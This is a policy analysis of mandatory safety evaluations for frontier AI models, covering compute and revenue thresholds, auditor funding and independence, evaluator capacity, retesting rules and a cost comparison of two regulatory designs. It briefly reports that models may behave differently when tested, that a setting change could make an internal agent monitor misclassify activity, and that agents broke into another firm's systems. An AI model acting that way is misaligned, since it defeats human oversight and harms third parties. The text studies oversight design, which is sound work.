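The best argument against approval mandates is that the tests are immature. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. Models may also behave differently when tested. A fixed pass mark could therefore block harmless models and let dangerous ones through.

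Because there are so few frontier developers, one government team could get to know them all. But losing one challenger would hurt competition more than losing one of Europe's 21 stent makers. Five firms are also too few for the kind of comparison Rogers made across more than a hundred device types.

On balance, the differences favour a short mandatory check before release, limited to the few abilities that could cause mass harm. Most other scrutiny could focus on the company's practices over time. The tests are not yet good enough to support an approval system for every AI product.

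### Which developers to cover

Capability makes a model dangerous, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone tests it. Computing power is easier to measure in advance. Revenue shows who can afford an evaluation but has little to do with danger. Illinois, like California, combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in revenue, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that every threshold is a compromise, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp cutoff.

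Firms can avoid a computing threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model, keep it off the market and sell only the smaller one. If training the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and training the smaller model took 2 × 10^25, the smaller model would be at a fifth of the Illinois limit.

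A developer might also spread training across many small computing clusters to escape notice. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends registering clusters above a certain speed or amount of memory. Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK currently rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to check them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

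Computing thresholds also become outdated even if no firm tries to evade them. The computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be a sixteenth of the frontier level after two years, and would cover firms far behind the leaders. Brundage and colleagues add that counting only the computing used in initial training misses later reinforcement learning and the computing a model uses while it answers, both of which are increasingly important sources of ability.

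A revenue threshold misses laboratories with no sales. It could also miss a model that a large company puts in a separate firm, unless the law combines the revenue of related companies.

A sensible compromise would use computing power to decide which models get a cheap automated screening, counting any teacher models and models for internal use. The screening results would determine which models need a full evaluation, and the developer's revenue and spending would determine how much it pays. The medical device evidence supports testing dangerous models from small firms, because lawsuits seemed to discipline small device makers less than large ones.

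This could make an entrant take one test just to find out whether it needs another, but automated tests can cost less than $2 each. Technically skilled regulators could also quickly exempt models that plainly pose little risk, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

### Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months. A moderately thorough one would take months and cost $1 million or more, while continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain.

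The FDA's discount for small firms applies only to the agency's official fees. A fund for AI evaluations would help small firms more if it paid the evaluator's whole bill. A levy of 0.01 per cent on a company with $50 billion in revenue would raise $5 million, enough for about 11 basic audits. The help should depend on a firm's spending as well as its revenue, because the company might reasonably object to paying for a rival that has little revenue but a billion dollars from investors.

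Such a fund would also reduce a conflict of interest. In Illinois, a large developer must hire its own auditor every year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the audit checks whether a company follows its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with an undemanding safety plan could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan.

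Auditors who compete for a developer's business also have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues compare this danger to rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the audit business, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Careful auditors would profit from such rules, but Europe's breast implant scandal shows that the concern is real.

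A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from the levy. Developers may fear that an assigned evaluator will leak secrets or lack the right skills. The regulator could let developers reject an evaluator for a stated reason, and could bar the evaluator's staff from joining a competitor for a time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Other options include having insurers pay evaluators, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one method, because there is little evidence on which works best.

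Changing who pays evaluators doesn't remove every pressure on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law quoted by Krywko, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since evaluators may be reluctant to criticise people they have come to like. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

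Developers may also want to remove sensitive details from published reports. Charnock and colleagues would allow this only for narrow reasons, and would have the evaluator state whether the removed material affects the conclusions.

### Finding enough evaluators

Europe required new device certificates before it had enough certifiers, and AI legislators could easily repeat the mistake. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred full-time employees specialised in frontier AI safety evaluation. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

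Whether that is enough depends on how thorough the evaluations are. Suppose 100 people are available for required evaluations. In teams of five that take two months per model, they could complete 120 basic evaluations a year. In teams of 15 that take six months, they could complete about 13 thorough ones, fewer than the roughly 20 that the leading laboratories would need at the rate of release assumed earlier. Brundage and colleagues similarly think evaluators could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels but could not immediately meet demand for the most thorough audits.

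Evaluators also need access. Most outside evaluators of frontier AI have tested models only through an external connection, according to Charnock and colleagues. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could cause one of these systems to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. An outsider who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure would have had trouble finding this flaw.

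A second assessment, at OpenAI in July and August, was more limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days there investigating how the company's agents had broken into another firm's systems. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

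*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the necessary computing, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. A mandate should therefore require developers to provide access, not just submit to evaluation. It may also have to fund evaluators' computing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running a single coding benchmark on some models costs thousands of dollars, which is a burden for a small research group that tests many models.

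The Illinois audits start in 2028, which gives evaluators time to hire, but CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* still questions who will be able to do the work. The White House accord sets no deadline for its companies' auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

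The Illinois timetable also slightly favours incumbents. Companies that were already large when the governor signed the law have nearly 18 months to prepare. A developer that qualifies as large after the start date has 90 days before its duty begins, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If auditors are busy by then, the newcomer will have to compete with the auditors' existing clients for time.

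A mandate could begin only once the regulator has approved enough evaluators to handle the expected work. But developers might welcome endless delay, and evaluators might hesitate to hire until they know the mandate is coming. A fixed start date would give evaluators certainty, and a government team could check the most dangerous models until then. If the regulator has to postpone the mandate, it should do so for new models as well as old ones, unlike Europe's extension, which protected only devices already on sale.

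Evaluators also need some legal protection, because a developer might sue over an unfavourable report and usually has far more money than the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting evaluators who act in good faith and follow accepted practices, while ensuring that victims can still sue someone.

### Published criteria and deadlines

Reviews of some heart devices became much shorter after the FDA published what it expected from applicants, and thousands of drone applications failed because they left out information. An AI regulator could publish the abilities it measures, the evidence it needs and the results that would lead to restrictions. Developers might then train their models to pass, so the regulator should keep the test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues also propose that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on an evaluator's test material without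 permission.

A deadline for the regulator would help small developers budget for the wait, as it would help small device makers in Europe. The law should also require the regulator to accept every complete application for review, so that it cannot meet the deadline by turning away difficult cases.

The law also needs a rule for when the regulator misses a deadline. In Texas, a company whose driverless authorisation is suspended gets it back if the hearing doesn't take place in time. Automatic permission might suit an AI model with no sign of dangerous abilities, but it would be reckless for one that has already shown them. The law could instead require a regulator that is late on such a model to refund the fee and explain in writing what it still needs.

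### Retesting and reuse of earlier results

California requires driverless car companies to complete extra test miles before making certain changes. Illinois requires AI developers to publish a new transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model, according to Skadden. A retesting rule needs terms that an engineer can apply. The triggers could include a large amount of extra training, weaker safeguards, a new ability to control other computers, or a sharp rise in an automated test score. A faster or cheaper version with the same abilities would not need a new evaluation.

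Small changes can still add up, as they can when each new medical device only has to resemble the one before it, so the regulator should compare each update with the last version that had a full evaluation. If each update improves a model's success rate at hacking by 10 per cent, and the limit is a 25 per cent improvement, the third update would trigger a new evaluation. Developers can't always predict what an update will do, but they could find out by running a quick automated test before release.

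Reusing earlier results could spare entrants a lot of testing. A start-up that adapts a published AI model should be able to rely on the evaluation of the original and test only its own changes, much as an American medical device maker can seek clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to a competitor's.

When a new product relies on an earlier product's test results, it can also inherit that product's faults, as may have happened with some recalled medical devices. AI developers should be able to reuse results only when both products have the same underlying model and neither has an unresolved safety problem. Two models with similar test scores may have very different weaknesses. A company that trains its own model from scratch would therefore save little on testing, though it could still use published test methods.

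### Powers after release

California can now restrict a driverless service without shutting it down, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. An AI regulator could likewise order a model's most dangerous tools switched off or limited to vetted customers, or require closer monitoring. A developer that hosts its model could in principle comply within hours.

This approach depends on the regulator noticing the problem before serious harm occurs, and it hardly works for open-weight models. An open-weight developer could first offer its model on its own servers, where it can still correct mistakes, and publish the weights only after an evaluation of the model without its safeguards.

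As with driverless vehicles, a partial restriction could still bankrupt a specialist, such as a start-up that sells only security testing. For every restriction, the regulator should therefore list the evidence that would end it and set a date for deciding.

### Moving to general rules and lifting requirements

An AI regulator could follow the FAA's example with night flights by reviewing early models one at a time, then publishing conditions under which developers of similar models need only notify the regulator. This would help newcomers most, since experienced developers would already know what the reviewers accept.

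AI has no obvious equivalent of the drones' flashing light, and general rules can also impose fixed costs, as critics of the FAA's proposed long-range drone rule argue. The regulator could start with a general rule for minor variants of tested models, which it knows most about, and still let developers who don't fit the rule apply individually.

The medical device results also support dropping requirements for well-understood products, since doing so seemed safer for older types of device. But time on the market is a poor guide to how well an AI product is understood, because this year's model may have abilities that last year's lacked. The absence of disasters is also weak evidence of safety if disasters are rare.

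A better test is whether a model adds anything to what people can already do. Once anyone can download a model with a certain ability, evaluating another model for the same ability will usually prevent little harm. But free models with dangerous abilities could become an excuse to stop evaluating, so the regulator should still check whether a new model makes the ability cheaper or easier to use.

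The law could also make each requirement expire after, say, three years unless the regulator shows that the requirement still finds problems. The regulator would need to record each applicant's size and waiting time, any withdrawal, and the reasons for any refusal. Without such records, as with the FAA's drone waivers, nobody could tell whether the mandate favoured large firms. An expiry date could also let a useful requirement lapse through political neglect, so a short automatic extension would be wise if the review is late.

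### Two designs and three developers

The following example uses invented figures, guided by the estimates from Brundage and colleagues, to compare two possible mandates.

Under the strict design, developers choose and pay their evaluators. Every new model and substantial update needs a moderately thorough evaluation, which costs $1 million plus $500,000 in staff time. The criteria are unpublished and there is no deadline. For a new model, an experienced laboratory waits 12 weeks and a newcomer waits 20.

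Under the targeted design, the regulator assigns evaluators, publishes its criteria and decides within six weeks. A basic evaluation of a new model costs $500,000, and a short test of each update costs $100,000. An annual audit of the company costs $1 million and does not delay releases. Staff time costs another $500,000 a year. A levy of 0.01 per cent on the largest company's revenue pays the evaluators' bills for the two smaller developers.

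Each developer releases one new model and two updates a year. Only the wait for the new model counts, because older versions can stay on sale while the evaluator examines an update. The frontier laboratory has $50 billion in annual revenue, and its new model would raise that by a tenth. The well-funded entrant has $300 million in cash, no product and costs of $20 million a month. The open-weight developer has $20 million in cash and loses $3 million a month until its new model attracts customers.

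| | Frontier laboratory | Well-funded entrant | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict design** | | | |
| Evaluation costs | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Wait | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Cost of waiting | $1.15 billion in sales | $92 million | $14 million |
| Total burden | 2.3% of revenue | 32% of cash | 92% of cash |
| **Targeted design** | | | |
| Evaluation costs and levy | $7.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
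| Wait | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Cost of waiting | $577 million in sales | $28 million | $4 million |
| Total burden | 1.2% of revenue | 9% of cash | 23% of cash |

The laboratory loses the most money under both designs but is never in danger of closing. The strict design would use up nearly all of the open-weight developer's cash. The targeted design saves the entrant about $65 million by shortening the wait, but only $4 million in evaluation costs. Even if newcomers waited 12 weeks, like the laboratory, the strict design would take 20 per cent of the entrant's cash and 64 per cent of the open-weight developer's.

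The laboratory would also do better under the targeted design, since it would pay a $5 million levy but avoid $577 million in delayed sales. Its support for such a law would therefore be poor evidence that it wanted to exclude rivals.

The strict design does allow a more thorough check before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, a basic evaluation can miss abilities that take skill to bring out. If the yearly audit finds such an ability in a hosted model, the regulator can still restrict the model, but open weights cannot be recalled once they are released. An open-weight model that is close to the danger level should therefore get the longer evaluation before release. Under the targeted design, a 12-week wait would use up 44 per cent of the open-weight developer's cash, less whatever the developer earned by hosting the model during the wait.

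If that evaluation found that the model could help cause mass harm once users removed its safeguards, the developer could not publish the weights. The developer might go out of business as a result, but the cause would be the model's danger, not the price of the test. Under the strict design, the developer could hire an evaluator who tested the model only with its safeguards on, and then publish the weights.
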